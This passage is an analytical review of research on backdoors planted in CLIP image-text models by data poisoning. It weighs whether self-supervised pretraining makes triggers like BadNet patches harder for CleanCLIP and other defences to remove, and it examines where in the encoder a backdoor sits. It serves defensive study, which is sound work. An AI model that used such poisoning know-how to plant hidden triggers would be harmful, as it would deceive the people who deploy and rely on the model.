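The combined-loss models did much worse. On CC6M, lowering the ASR to 5% reduced accuracy by about 80%, which would take it from 23.86% to around 5%. A model that inaccurate is useless, so in practice the choice is between keeping the backdoor and discarding the model. With fully clean data, the same model still lost 45% of its accuracy.

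On CC3M, no version of the combined-loss model had an ASR below 90%. This result, which looks like the most extreme in the paper, comes from a narrower search than the others. Verma and colleagues tried only eight learning rates in this test, none above 0.00003, whereas with clean data they had gone up to 0.004 on the same model. Higher rates might have lowered the ASR and reduced accuracy somewhat, as they did on CC6M, where the search went up to 0.0007. The narrow search less easily explains the difference between the two kinds of model, because the paper gives a single list of rates for CC3M, and those rates lowered the contrastive-only model's ASR to 30–50%.

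## Is the pretraining objective really the cause?

The pretraining objective is probably the cause, though the experiments don't prove it. The combined-loss model did worse in all five matched comparisons. If the objective made no difference and each comparison were a fair coin toss, the contrastive-only model would do better in all five about 3% of the time.

But the five experiments were not independent. One group ran them all in much the same way, so some difference other than the loss could be present in every one. Repeating an experiment in new settings protects well against chance, but not against a flaw the settings share.

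### What else differed between the models

The main worry is batch size, which differed along with the objective. Verma and colleagues report training all their contrastive-only models on batches of 256 pairs and all their combined-loss models on batches of 128. Memory is a likely reason for the difference, because a batch of 128 pairs already contains 256 images once the altered copies are included.

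Both kinds of model were trained for 64 passes through the data, so halving the batch size doubled the number of updates, from about 1.5 million to about 3 million on CC6M. The starting learning rate was the same. The extra updates could embed the backdoor more firmly in the parameters. A poisoned pair also makes up a larger share of a smaller batch, so it has more influence on the updates that include it.

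A smaller batch could also make a backdoor easier to remove. With a batch of 128, the contrastive loss compares each image with only 127 wrong captions instead of 255. That makes the task easier, and the model may learn less from it, including less about the trigger. On balance, though, the smaller batch seems more likely to make a backdoor harder to remove. If so, it exaggerates the gap between the two kinds of model, and nothing in the paper rules this out.

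The original CleanCLIP experiments provide a partial check. Bansal and colleagues pretrained their contrastive-only models with a batch size of 128, and CleanCLIP still easily removed most of the BadNet backdoor, so that batch size does not by itself make a backdoor hard to remove.

The check is only partial because that model never got down to 5%. Bansal and colleagues got a BadNet model of this kind down to 2.5% by cleaning it on SBU Captions, but it lost 21% of its accuracy, no better than the combined-loss model's 17% on CC3M. The different captions and learning rate may explain that loss, so the clearest test would be to train a contrastive-only model on batches of 128, with everything else as in Verma and colleagues' experiments, and clean it with the same search.

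The rule for choosing checkpoints probably biased the results against the finding. Verma and colleagues matched the combined-loss model to the other model's accuracy, so they did not clean its most accurate checkpoint. If the chosen checkpoint came from earlier in training, the model had seen the poisoned pairs fewer times and still had more to learn from clean ones. Both differences should make cleaning look more effective.

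The opposite effect is also possible. The learning rate falls gradually over pretraining, so a model taken partway through is less settled and might lose its skills more easily when training resumes. Cleaning the combined-loss model at its most accurate checkpoint would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. The problem affects the test on the public CLIP model less, because both copies started from the same finished parameters. For the same reason, luck in the original pretraining can't explain the gap between them, though the difference in batch size still could.

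The difference in how many learning rates were tried is the easiest to dismiss as the cause of the gap. The uneven search on CC6M favoured the combined-loss model, and the gap also appeared on CC3M, where the searches were identical.

Chance is another possible explanation. A random seed fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce somewhat different models. Verma and colleagues report one model for each condition, with no repeats under other seeds and no error bars. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 46 percentage points on CC6M, but it could more plausibly explain the 11-point gap for the vision transformer.

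Chance also matters more for the combined-loss models, which are less stable during cleaning. The best version from a second training run might be better or worse.

Verma and colleagues added comparisons in the 2025 version that show the result holds more widely. These comparisons still use the same two batch sizes, so they don't address the main confound.

Bansal and colleagues' results support the contrastive-only half of the finding. The team never cleaned its combined-loss models, but the results for those models fit less well with Verma and colleagues'. On CC3M with BadNet poisoning, adding the self-supervised loss lowered zero-shot accuracy from 19.06% to 16.62%, whereas Verma and colleagues found that it raised accuracy. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the added loss also blocked the label-consistent attack almost completely, with an ASR of 0.01%. The same kind of attack reached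 an ASR of 88% in Verma and colleagues' combined-loss model, which was trained on CC6M with twice as many poisoned pairs.

Two groups added much the same loss but got different effects on accuracy and on one of the attacks. They used different learning rates, datasets and numbers of poisoned pairs, and any of these could explain the difference. A developer who pretrains with both losses under a different recipe shouldn't expect the same 45% drop, and might not even get the backdoor.

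### How much of the loss comes from the search?

Verma and colleagues also tried longer cleaning, more trusted data and more weight on the self-supervised loss, to see whether a better cleaning procedure would work on the combined-loss CC6M model.

| Cleaning | Learning rates tried | Relative accuracy loss at an ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 20 passes, 100,000 pairs, equal weights | 23 | 45% |
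| Up to 100 passes | 13 | 24% |
| 200,000 pairs | 14 | about 90% |
| Self-supervised weight of 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 4 per weight | no clear trend |

*Results for the combined-loss CC6M model, from Verma and colleagues.*

Longer cleaning helped a lot. With a loss of 24%, the model has an accuracy of about 18%, compared with 13% after the standard cleaning. Some of the improvement may come from having more versions to choose from. Runs of 50 and 100 passes at 13 learning rates produce 1,950 versions, against 460 in the main search. But a defender would care about the result either way, and 100 passes still take little compute, at about 78,000 updates, or less than 3% of the number in pretraining.

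Verma and colleagues describe CleanCLIP as ineffective even after 100 passes, which seems a little harsh given that the extra passes recovered almost half of the lost accuracy. They didn't go beyond 100, so the loss might fall further. This casts more doubt on the 45% figure than on the claim that the pretraining objective is the cause. The contrastive-only model needed only 20 passes and lost no accuracy, so there is still a large difference between the two models.

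The result for more data is odd, because a 90% loss would leave an accuracy of about 2.4%, and more clean data should not do that to a model. When Bansal and colleagues increased the trusted pairs from 50,000 to 100,000 for a contrastive-only model, the BadNet ASR after cleaning fell from 50% to 10%, and accuracy stayed at about 18%.

The 90% figure also can't be the best result a defender could get with 200,000 pairs, because they could discard half of the pairs, run the standard cleaning and lose only 45%. It must therefore depend more on the search than on the data.

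The most likely explanation is a gap in the learning rates. With 200,000 pairs, Verma and colleagues tried 0.0001 and 0.001 but nothing in between, whereas the main search had four rates in that range. Perhaps 0.0001 was too low to remove the backdoor, and 0.001 removed it along with nearly everything else the model had learned. The paper doesn't report which rate gave the best result, so this is a guess, but it fits other results for combined-loss models, in which higher rates lower both ASR and accuracy.

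A coarse search can raise the measured loss from 45% to 90%, so a search finer than the main one might have brought it below 45%. The main search skipped the values between 0.0001 and 0.0003 and between 0.0006 and 0.001. Published losses for combined-loss models are therefore best read as upper limits on the loss needed to remove the backdoor. The same is true of contrastive-only models, except that the ResNet-50 models trained from scratch had no loss left to reduce.

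The test of heavier weights on the self-supervised loss has a similar weakness. No weight from 2 to 8 removed the backdoor without a large drop in accuracy. Increasing the weight did not reliably help, although it did in the contrastive-only models of Bansal and colleagues.

The test is good evidence that extra self-supervision does not dramatically help a model that already had it in pretraining, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a modest improvement. The search covered only four learning rates for each heavier self-supervision weight, compared with 23 for the standard weight, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

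### Does the 5% limit create the difference?

The 5% limit is strict. Bansal and colleagues' main BadNet results would fail it, with an ASR of 10.46% at the default settings and 7.7% with the heavier weight.

Both kinds of model have to meet the same limit, so it doesn't directly favour either, but it can affect the accuracy gap between them. Every version that meets a 5% limit also meets a 10% limit, so loosening the limit can only raise the best accuracy or leave it unchanged. The contrastive-only ResNet-50 models already met the 5% limit without losing accuracy, while the combined-loss models had lost a lot, so a looser limit would probably shrink the gap.

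How much it would shrink depends on how much accuracy is lost in removing the last few points of ASR. Bansal and colleagues lowered the public CLIP model's ASR to 17%, and it lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Verma and colleagues lowered it to 5%, and the model lost 17%. The two groups poisoned and cleaned the model differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that removing the last few points of ASR can reduce accuracy far more than the earlier reduction does.

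There is still a decent case for the strict limit, because an attacker who can submit several images will soon get one through if the trigger works on one in ten. But a single limit reduces a gradual trade-off to pass or fail, so a model with a 6% attack success rate would fail even if it kept most of its accuracy. Reporting the best accuracy at several limits, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, would show whether the combined-loss models are hard to clean at every limit or only at the strictest.

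### Is the backdoor "stronger"?

Verma and colleagues explain their result by saying that the combined objective plants the backdoor more strongly. However, the main evidence for this is that the backdoor is hard to remove, which is the result they are trying to explain.

The ASRs before cleaning don't support it, since those of the combined-loss ResNet-50 models were a little lower than their rivals', not higher.

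Even when the pretraining loss is the same, models with similar ASRs can differ in how firmly the backdoor is embedded. Bansal and colleagues put 1,500 BadNet pairs into training sets of 500,000 and 3 million pairs and trained a contrastive-only model on each. Before cleaning, the ASRs were almost equal, at 99.73% and 99.94%. After cleaning with equal loss weights, the ASR was 24.66% for the model trained on 500,000 pairs and 10.46% for the one trained on 3 million.

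Once a trigger works on nearly every image, ASR before cleaning can barely rise, even if the model learns the backdoor more firmly. Measuring how firmly the model has learned it would require a different metric, such as how far the parameters must move before the trigger stops working. Without such a metric, "a stronger backdoor" mostly means one that is harder to remove.

### Does a "stronger objective" mean self-supervision?

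Verma and colleagues also call the combined objective "stronger", meaning that it tends to produce more accurate models. The abstract of the workshop version, *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, calls it "a better alternative". The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the general rule that better pretraining objectives make backdoors harder to remove, which readers might infer from this wording.

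The difference in cleaning remained when the models were matched on accuracy, which is much of what "stronger" is supposed to mean, so greater accuracy can't have caused it. Comparing across datasets leads to the same conclusion. The contrastive-only model trained on CC6M was much more accurate than the combined-loss model trained on CC3M, at about 24% against 17%, yet only the less accurate model lost accuracy in cleaning. And when Verma and colleagues poisoned the public model by fine-tuning, the copy trained with the combined loss was slightly less accurate but still harder to clean.

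A proper test of the broad conclusion would use objectives that improve accuracy without this kind of self-supervision. Verma and colleagues mention two candidates in their review of earlier work but include neither in their comparisons. FILIP applies CLIP's matching to the separate pieces that the encoders process instead of to whole images and captions, and CoCa adds a loss for writing captions. If backdoors were easy to remove from such models, that would suggest self-supervision is what makes removal hard, while difficulty removing them would be a reason to reconsider the broad conclusion.

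The experiments also always applied self-supervision to both images and text, so we can't tell which of the two matters. It is probably the images, since the trigger is in the picture. The answer would matter in practice because SLIP, one of the methods that motivated the study, applies self-supervision only to images, so its objective is not exactly the one that Verma and colleagues tested.

The self-supervised loss also always had the same weight as the contrastive loss in pretraining. Trying a half, a quarter and a tenth of that weight, with the batch size fixed, would show whether the backdoor becomes harder to remove as self-supervision increases. A steady increase in difficulty would be much better evidence of cause than another comparison of full weight with zero. It is also unknown how removal would be affected by other kinds of self-supervision, such as masked prediction, in which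 a model learns to fill in hidden parts of an image or a sentence instead of matching two altered copies.

The design supports the claim that adding equally weighted self-supervised losses for images and text, together with using a smaller batch, makes it harder for CleanCLIP to remove a backdoor without losing accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Self-supervision is the most plausible cause, because Bansal and colleagues' models could be cleaned with little loss of accuracy despite a batch size of 128, and the uneven searches mostly favoured the combined-loss models. The direction of the effect seems fairly safe to rely on, but its size doesn't, since five times as much cleaning cut the largest accuracy loss almost in half.

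## Does cleaning fail because it repeats the pretraining loss?

The simplest explanation for why self-supervised pretraining makes a backdoor hard to remove is that CleanCLIP repeats a loss the model was already trained on. A contrastive-only model is first trained on the self-supervised loss during cleaning, so that loss can change it a lot. A combined-loss model has already spent dozens of passes minimising it. If the model is already very good at matching images with their altered copies, further training on this loss may not change the encoders enough to remove the backdoor, and the trigger would keep working.

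Cleaning with the contrastive loss barely affected the backdoor when Bansal and colleagues tried it on models pretrained with that loss alone. The trusted pairs also came from the pretraining collection, so this cleaning repeated the data as well as the loss.

### How a loss runs out of things to change

Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, worked out how strongly a loss of this kind pulls on an embedding. Take one image with embedding $x_j$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to the image's own altered copy. To reduce the loss for that image, $x_j$ should move in the direction

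$$\frac{1-p_j}{\tau}\left(\tilde{x}_j-\sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\tilde{x}_k\right)$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and are largest for the wrong copies that look most like the image. The bracket gives the direction, towards the image's own copy and away from the others. The factor $1-p_j$ sets how strong the pull is, from close to 1 when the model can't identify the right copy to close to 0 when it identifies it easily.

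An example with invented numbers shows how far the pull can fall. A batch of 128 contains one right copy and 127 wrong ones. If the image has similarity $s$ to its own copy and $r$ to each of the others, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+127\,e^{-(s-r)/\tau}}$$

With a temperature of 0.07, two imaginary models come out like this:

| Invented model | Similarity to own copy | Similarity to each other copy | Probability of own copy | Pull |
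|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the self-supervised loss | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Already trained on it | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The pull is about 1,300 times weaker in the model that has already trained on the loss. If real models differed by even roughly this much, raising the weight of the self-supervised loss to 8, the highest Verma and colleagues tried, would offset very little of the difference.

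AdamW rescales updates, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily make them small, but their direction still depends on the relative sizes of the two losses' gradients. If the self-supervised gradient is tiny and the contrastive gradient isn't, the updates follow the contrastive loss almost entirely. CleanCLIP is then close to the contrastive fine-tuning that left the ASR at 99.8%.

Cleaning can reduce a combined-loss model's accuracy by almost half, so it clearly changes the model. It must fail because the updates mostly stop pointing in a direction that separates the backdoor from the model's useful abilities, so a defender who raises the learning rate damages both.

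### What would confirm it

Real models may be very different from the invented ones. The temperature alone makes a big difference, and training adjusts it. With the same embeddings, lowering the temperature from 0.07 to 0.03 would reduce the pull from 0.88 to 0.14 for the model that is new to the loss.

A researcher could easily measure the pull before the first cleaning update by running the same trusted images and altered copies through both poisoned models and recording the average pull for each. Both runs should use the same batch size and each model's own temperature. If the explanation is right, the pull should be much smaller in the combined-loss model. Comparing the size of the gradients from the two losses would also help, because it would show which loss sets the direction of the updates. Verma and colleagues report neither measurement.

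Even a small pull would not prove that its weakness causes the failure. Testing this would require restoring the pull and seeing whether cleaning improves. Yeh and colleagues' version of the loss could do this. It leaves the matching copy out of the denominator, which removes the factor $1-p_j$ from the gradient, so the pull no longer fades as the task gets easier. In ordinary self-supervised training with batches of 256, this change raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.8% to 65.9%, so the fading pull can matter in practice. If cleaning combined-loss models with this version worked much better, that would be strong evidence for the repeated-loss explanation.

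### Adding a loss the model had not seen

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma and colleagues tested the explanation differently by adding a third loss, deep clustering, to CleanCLIP's two. The combined-loss CC6M model had not trained on deep clustering before.

Deep clustering, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an image encoder as if it had labelled data. It first sorts the images into groups and treats each group number as a label, known as a pseudo-label. It then trains a linear classifier on top of the encoder to predict the pseudo-labels, and the encoder changes along with the classifier:

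$$L = L_{\text{image-text}} + L_{\text{unimodal}} + L_{\text{cluster}}$$

The researchers got pseudo-labels in two ways. In one version, they grouped the images into 1,000 clusters by the model's own embeddings. In the other, they used SigLIP, a much stronger image-text model with a zero-shot accuracy of 83%, to assign each image to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They call the SigLIP version a cheating experiment, because deep clustering isn't supposed to have labels that good. Its purpose was to find the best result that deep clustering could hope for. (A defender who already had a clean copy of SigLIP would have little reason to rescue a model with an accuracy of 24%.)

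Neither version cleaned the model. Verma and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP doesn't fail just because it repeats the pretraining loss, and that the combined objective must have planted the backdoor more strongly.

The failure is evidence against the repeated-loss explanation, but the version with the model's own clusters is only weak evidence. Clustering usually assigns each embedding to the nearest of 1,000 centres, and a linear classifier can reproduce that rule almost perfectly without any change to the encoder. The classifier starts from random values each time the pseudo-labels change, so early training does change the encoder somewhat. But the task requires little that the encoder can't already do, even though the loss is new to the model.

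The SigLIP version is a better test, because its labels contain information the model doesn't have. Such labels can probably remove a backdoor, since the ASR fell to between 0% and 0.17% for all four attacks when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoders of contrastive-only models on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos. Training a combined-loss model to predict the same 1,000 classes did not remove its backdoor, which suggests that the backdoor survives for some reason other than cleaning with a loss already used in pretraining.

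However, the two experiments differ in several ways. Each ImageNet photo was chosen to show one of the 1,000 classes, while many web images show none of them, so SigLIP had to assign poor labels to some of the trusted images. Bansal and colleagues also measured the ASR with the newly trained classifier, whereas the deep-clustering test used the zero-shot method, which also relies on the text encoder, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

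Adding the new loss to the old ones may also have limited its effect. If the old losses really had small gradients by then, the new loss should have determined most of the first updates. But the old losses' gradients would grow as soon as the encoder moved away from their minimum, and this could keep the encoder close to where it started. Replacing the self-supervised loss with the SigLIP labels would have been a cleaner test.

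Verma and colleagues applied deep clustering only to the combined-loss model, so the most useful missing experiment is to try it on a contrastive-only model as a control. If it cleaned that model, its failure on the combined-loss model would be strong evidence that the combined-loss model is harder to clean. If it failed on both, deep clustering would be a poor way to remove backdoors.

Even with a perfect control, the failure of one different loss couldn't rule out that cleaning fails because it repeats the pretraining loss, since another new loss might succeed. Even if that explanation were ruled out, a stronger backdoor wouldn't be the only one left.

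### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Verma and colleagues also tried two methods that disturb the parameters directly.

Heavy regularisation, which Zhu and colleagues had proposed in 2023 for removing backdoors, adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. In its usual form, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{regularised}} = L + \mu \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that help with the trusted pairs lower $L$, so they can stay large. The penalty should shrink those that only serve the trigger, because they don't lower $L$ on trigger-free data. This works only if the backdoor and ordinary recognition mostly use different parameters. If they depend on the same ones, the penalty can't remove the backdoor without hurting recognition.

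The team added the penalty to the contrastive loss, to the self-supervised loss and to their sum. No combination of settings removed the backdoor while keeping the model accurate.

The other method, shrink-and-perturb, comes from Ash and Adams, who proposed it in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) for models that continue training when new data arrive. It changes the parameters once, before fine-tuning begins:

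$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \lambda\theta_0 + p_0, \qquad p_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Every parameter shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ and then receives random noise of typical size $\sigma$. In many networks, shrinking alone largely preserves how strongly the units in a layer respond relative to one another. It also makes the noise larger relative to the parameters, twice as large when $\lambda = 0.5$.

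Verma and colleagues made many copies of the combined-loss model by shrinking its weights and adding noise, then measured each copy's accuracy and ASR. They used CleanCLIP to clean the most accurate copy with an ASR below 15%, but this also failed.

The shrink-and-perturb result may be better evidence against the repeated-loss explanation than the deep-clustering test, although the researchers don't present it that way. Shrink-and-perturb raises the loss, and Ash and Adams attribute part of its success to how this rebalances the gradients. A perturbed model should be worse at matching altered copies of the same input, so the self-supervised loss should have room to fall again. If cleaning failed only because that loss was already low, it should have worked better after shrink-and-perturb.

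The size of the improvement depends on how much the noise raised the self-supervised loss in the chosen copy, which nobody has reported either. That copy had also lost most of its backdoor, and probably much of its accuracy, before cleaning started. Cleaning may not have restored the accuracy, because 100,000 pairs are less than 2% of the model's original training data. Or it may have restored both the accuracy and the backdoor. That would be far more worrying, because it would mean that training on clean pairs can revive a backdoor that noise had mostly disabled.

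The search ranges are hard to pin down for all three methods, because the main text and the appendix of *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective* disagree:

| Method | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Deep clustering | 10 passes, 8 learning rates | 20 passes, 9 learning rates (0.000005 to 0.001), 8 clustering weights (0.1 to 50) |
| Heavy regularisation | 10 passes, 8 learning rates, 9 penalty strengths | 20 passes, 8 learning rates (0.000003 to 0.005), 9 penalty strengths (0.2 to 100) |
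| Shrink-and-perturb | 20 passes, 8 learning rates, 15 values of $\lambda$ and 5 noise levels | 20 passes, 9 learning rates (0.00001 to 0.001), 17 values of $\lambda$ (0.1 to 1) and 15 noise levels (0.00001 to 4) |

Most of these differences probably don't matter much, but the clustering weight does. At a weight of 50, the new loss should have outweighed the old ones, which would answer part of the objection that the researchers only added the new loss to the old ones.

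A bigger limitation is that the paper plots the results of these attempts but doesn't state how much each one reduced accuracy. Verma and colleagues also count their longer runs of ordinary cleaning as a failure, although those helped a lot, so "failed" could mean anything from a useful improvement to none.

### Which explanations survive

Repeating the pretraining loss may be part of why cleaning fails, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Cleaning also failed with SigLIP labels and with shrink-and-perturb, and using a loss that is new to the model doesn't guarantee easy cleaning. The contrastive-only vision transformer had never trained on the self-supervised loss, but it still lost 30% of its accuracy when CleanCLIP removed its backdoor.

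All of these results fit the idea that the combined objective plants the backdoor more strongly, but to be useful, that idea would have to explain how self-supervision strengthens the backdoor.

The self-supervised loss in pretraining could make a backdoor harder to remove by training the encoder to recognise the trigger. Only one CC6M pair in 2,000 carried the patch, so a batch of 128 contained a poisoned image about once in every 16 batches, and almost never contained two. When one did, the patch made it much easier to match the poisoned image to its altered copy, as long as the alterations left the patch visible. The loss would then have rewarded the encoder for recognising the patch even when it was rotated or recoloured. Singh and colleagues found that CleanCLIP is weak against triggers that survive its alterations, so it would be less effective on such a model.

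This would also explain why the public CLIP model became harder to clean when self-supervision was used only while it learned the backdoor. None of the experiments tests this idea, but a test would take little compute. Before any cleaning, a researcher could apply the usual alterations to triggered images and count how often each model still classifies them as "banana". If the idea is right, the combined-loss model should do so more often, relative to its ASR on unaltered images.

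It is also possible that the backdoor is no harder to remove than usual, but that a combined-loss model loses more accuracy than a contrastive-only model when fine-tuned at the learning rates that remove a backdoor. Running CleanCLIP on an unpoisoned combined-loss model would show how much of the 45% accuracy loss is unrelated to the backdoor.

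## Where in the model is the backdoor stored?

In the CLIP models that researchers have examined, the backdoor is stored mostly in the image encoder, and a defender who has examples of the trigger can remove it with little loss of accuracy. None of these studies examined the internals of a combined-loss model, so it remains unclear whether self-supervised pretraining changes how a backdoor is stored.

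### Two hypotheses

The link hypothesis is that the backdoor is mainly a connection between the trigger and the target caption. The image encoder detects the trigger and moves the image's embedding towards "a photo of a banana", using parameters that do little else. Realigning images with images and texts with texts, as CleanCLIP does, should break this connection without damaging the useful features.

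The feature hypothesis is that the image encoder has learned the trigger as one of the features it uses to group pictures, like stripes or fur. The encoder would then detect the trigger with many of the same parameters it uses for ordinary shapes and textures, so training that disables the response to the trigger would also damage useful features.

The image encoder plays a large role in both hypotheses. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of how CLIP backdoors behave when developers reuse a model, separates attacks on the encoders' representations from attacks that may depend on the image-text score. It puts data poisoning in the first group because the backdoor also shows up in classifiers built on frozen image features. The hypotheses therefore differ mainly in how much they say the backdoor shares with the model's ordinary abilities.

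Self-supervised pretraining on poisoned images could teach the model to detect the trigger as a visual feature, not just link it to a caption. A triggered image and its altered copy usually share the trigger, so detecting it makes them easy to match. This reason to detect the trigger doesn't depend on the banana caption, so it would remain if cleaning broke the link between them. Detecting the trigger in altered copies probably also requires the general-purpose detectors that ordinary recognition relies on.

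This is an inference. Verma and colleagues measured how hard the backdoor was to remove, but they did not locate it.

### The image encoder can hold the whole backdoor

A CLIP model can learn a backdoor without any change to its text encoder. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) poisoned copies of a public CLIP model while keeping the text encoder fixed, so only the image encoder could learn the backdoor. The trigger still worked on between 91% and almost 100% of test images, depending on the dataset and the trigger.

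Removing a backdoor doesn't require changing the text encoder. Bansal and colleagues nearly eliminated the backdoors in their contrastive-only models by fine-tuning only the image encoders, on 50 labelled ImageNet photos for each of the 1,000 classes. Five photos per class were enough to bring the attack success rate of the BadNet and blended backdoors to 0%, although accuracy was about 12%, compared with about 41% for the full set. The attack success rate ended at 0.15% or less whether the model had seen 75, 300 or 1,500 poisoned pairs in pretraining.

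This is strong evidence about which encoder matters in a contrastive-only model, but weaker evidence about whether the backdoor shares parameters with useful features. The encoder learned a good deal about ImageNet from the labelled photos, which could hide some damage to those features.

In the same experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average embedding distance between an image and its copy with the blended trigger from 1.62 to 0.71. CleanCLIP reduced it further, to 0.57, yet the trigger still worked on about 10% of images after CleanCLIP and on none after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the two success rates come from different classifiers, but it suggests that an encoder can still respond to a trigger that no longer causes images to be classified as "banana". If so, fine-tuning can break the link between the trigger and the target label without erasing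 the trigger feature from the encoder, and ASR measures only whether the link is broken.

### Heads, layers and neurons

A vision transformer divides a picture into squares and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between squares, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can split the final embedding into their contributions and see which ones change when a trigger is added to the picture.

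*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined several attacks and found that the backdoor's location depends on the trigger. Patches mainly affect attention heads, concentrated in the last layer. Triggers that cover the whole picture mainly affect MLPs, spread over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer are unaffected, and a few keep their original specialities, such as colour or location. The comparison does not cover different pretraining recipes.

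*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its experiment fine-tuned the public CLIP model ViT-L/14 into two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using clean data for one and data with a BadNet backdoor for the other. A tool called TEXTSPAN described in words what each attention head responds to. Adding the trigger to a picture barely changed these descriptions in the clean classifier, but in the backdoored one, heads in the 20th and 23rd layers switched to entirely different concepts. Both classifiers started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment didn't compare pretraining recipes either.

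Both results slightly favour the link hypothesis, because a backdoor that occupies some late heads but not others should be removable without wrecking the encoder. But an effect in late heads doesn't prove that the backdoor is stored there. An early layer might detect the patch and pass the information on, and this kind of decomposition would attribute the effect to the later head that used it. The findings about heads also don't carry over directly to Verma and colleagues' main models, whose ResNet-50 encoders consist mostly of convolutions.

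Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, worked mainly with a ResNet-50. They took OpenAI's public model, poisoned it by fine-tuning and looked for the parts that react most to the trigger. For each layer they computed

$$\text{diff} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{triggered}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{triggered}}$ are the layer's average activations (the outputs of its units) on clean and triggered images. They kept the layers whose score was more than one standard deviation above the mean, and used clustering to pick out the most sensitive neurons within them. Then they retrained only those neurons, with one loss that makes them respond alike to clean and triggered images and another that preserves the model's image-text similarities. The defence reconstructs the trigger first, so it doesn't need the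 attacker's original.

For a BadNet backdoor, the ASR fell from 87.73% to 0.02% and accuracy fell from 58.21% to 56.12%, a relative loss of under 4%. CleanCLIP reduced the same model's accuracy by about 11% in relative terms and left an ASR of 4.62%.

The backdoor seems to share these neurons with ordinary recognition. In a test on a different attack, Sun and colleagues switched off the loss that preserves similarities and retrained the same kind of neurons. Accuracy fell to 0.12%, about what random guessing would give. Retraining neurons that served only the trigger could not have lowered accuracy that much. Careful retraining can still separate the backdoor from ordinary recognition.

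The same paper found that images triggered with BadCLIP formed their own cluster in embedding space, even though BadCLIP's patch is designed to place them near real photos of the target class. Huang et al. (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that standard methods for spotting local outliers easily pick out poisoned samples in CLIP. Both findings fit the separate cluster of triggered images in Bansal and colleagues' contrastive-only models.

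### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested separability more directly, by treating the backdoor as a direction in the space of all the model's parameters. Their method takes the poisoned model, with parameters $\theta_b$, and trains it a little further on triggered images with the target label. This strengthens the backdoor and gives new parameters $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference is the trigger vector, and the method then moves the model the opposite way:

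$$\hat{\tau}_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat{\theta}_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat{\tau}_t$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to move, and the researchers chose it using a small validation set. If the backdoor shared most of its parameters with useful abilities and no single direction could separate them, this subtraction would ruin both.

In the experiments closest to CleanCLIP's setting, Abdelraheem and colleagues poisoned both encoders of public CLIP models by fine-tuning them on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. They estimated the trigger vector from 1,500 triggered pairs and compared the result with two kinds of fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs.

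| Model and trigger | Poisoned | Contrastive loss alone | CleanCLIP | Trigger vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, patch | 61.69 / 84.48 | 51.41 / 13.72 | 51.41 / 4.11 | 59.28 / 0.38 |
| ViT-B/32, blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 51.77 / 2.01 | 51.02 / 0.05 | 60.46 / 0.09 |
| ViT-B/32, warped | 61.32 / 93.12 | 51.58 / 0.05 | 51.09 / 0.04 | 60.14 / 0.05 |
| ViT-L/14, patch | 74.89 / 99.93 | 69.65 / 58.04 | 68.99 / 1.38 | 74.16 / 0.14 |

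*Zero-shot accuracy / ASR, in per cent, from Abdelraheem and colleagues. ViT-L/14 is the larger model.*

On the smaller model, CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by about 17% in relative terms, whichever trigger it was removing, while subtraction reduced it by between 1.5% and 4%. On the larger model with a patch trigger, CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by about 8% and subtraction by about 1%.

The researchers also checked whether the clean and triggered behaviour really come from separate changes to the parameters. They started from the total change between the public model $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and the poisoned one, and split it into a trigger part $\tau_t$ and a remainder $\tau_c$. If the two parts are independent, adding both to the public model should give the same answers on clean images as adding $\tau_c$ alone, and the same answers on triggered images as adding $\tau_t$ alone. The error adds up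 the shares of images on which the answers differ:

$$\xi(\alpha_c,\alpha_t) = \Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[f_{c}\neq f_{c+t}\big] + \Pr_{\text{triggered}}\big[f_{t}\neq f_{c+t}\big]$$

Here $f_c$, $f_t$ and $f_{c+t}$ are the predictions of the public model after adding $\alpha_c\tau_c$, $\alpha_t\tau_t$ or both. The error is zero by construction when both scales are zero, so the relevant result is the size of the low-error region, which Abdelraheem and colleagues found to be large for all three triggers.

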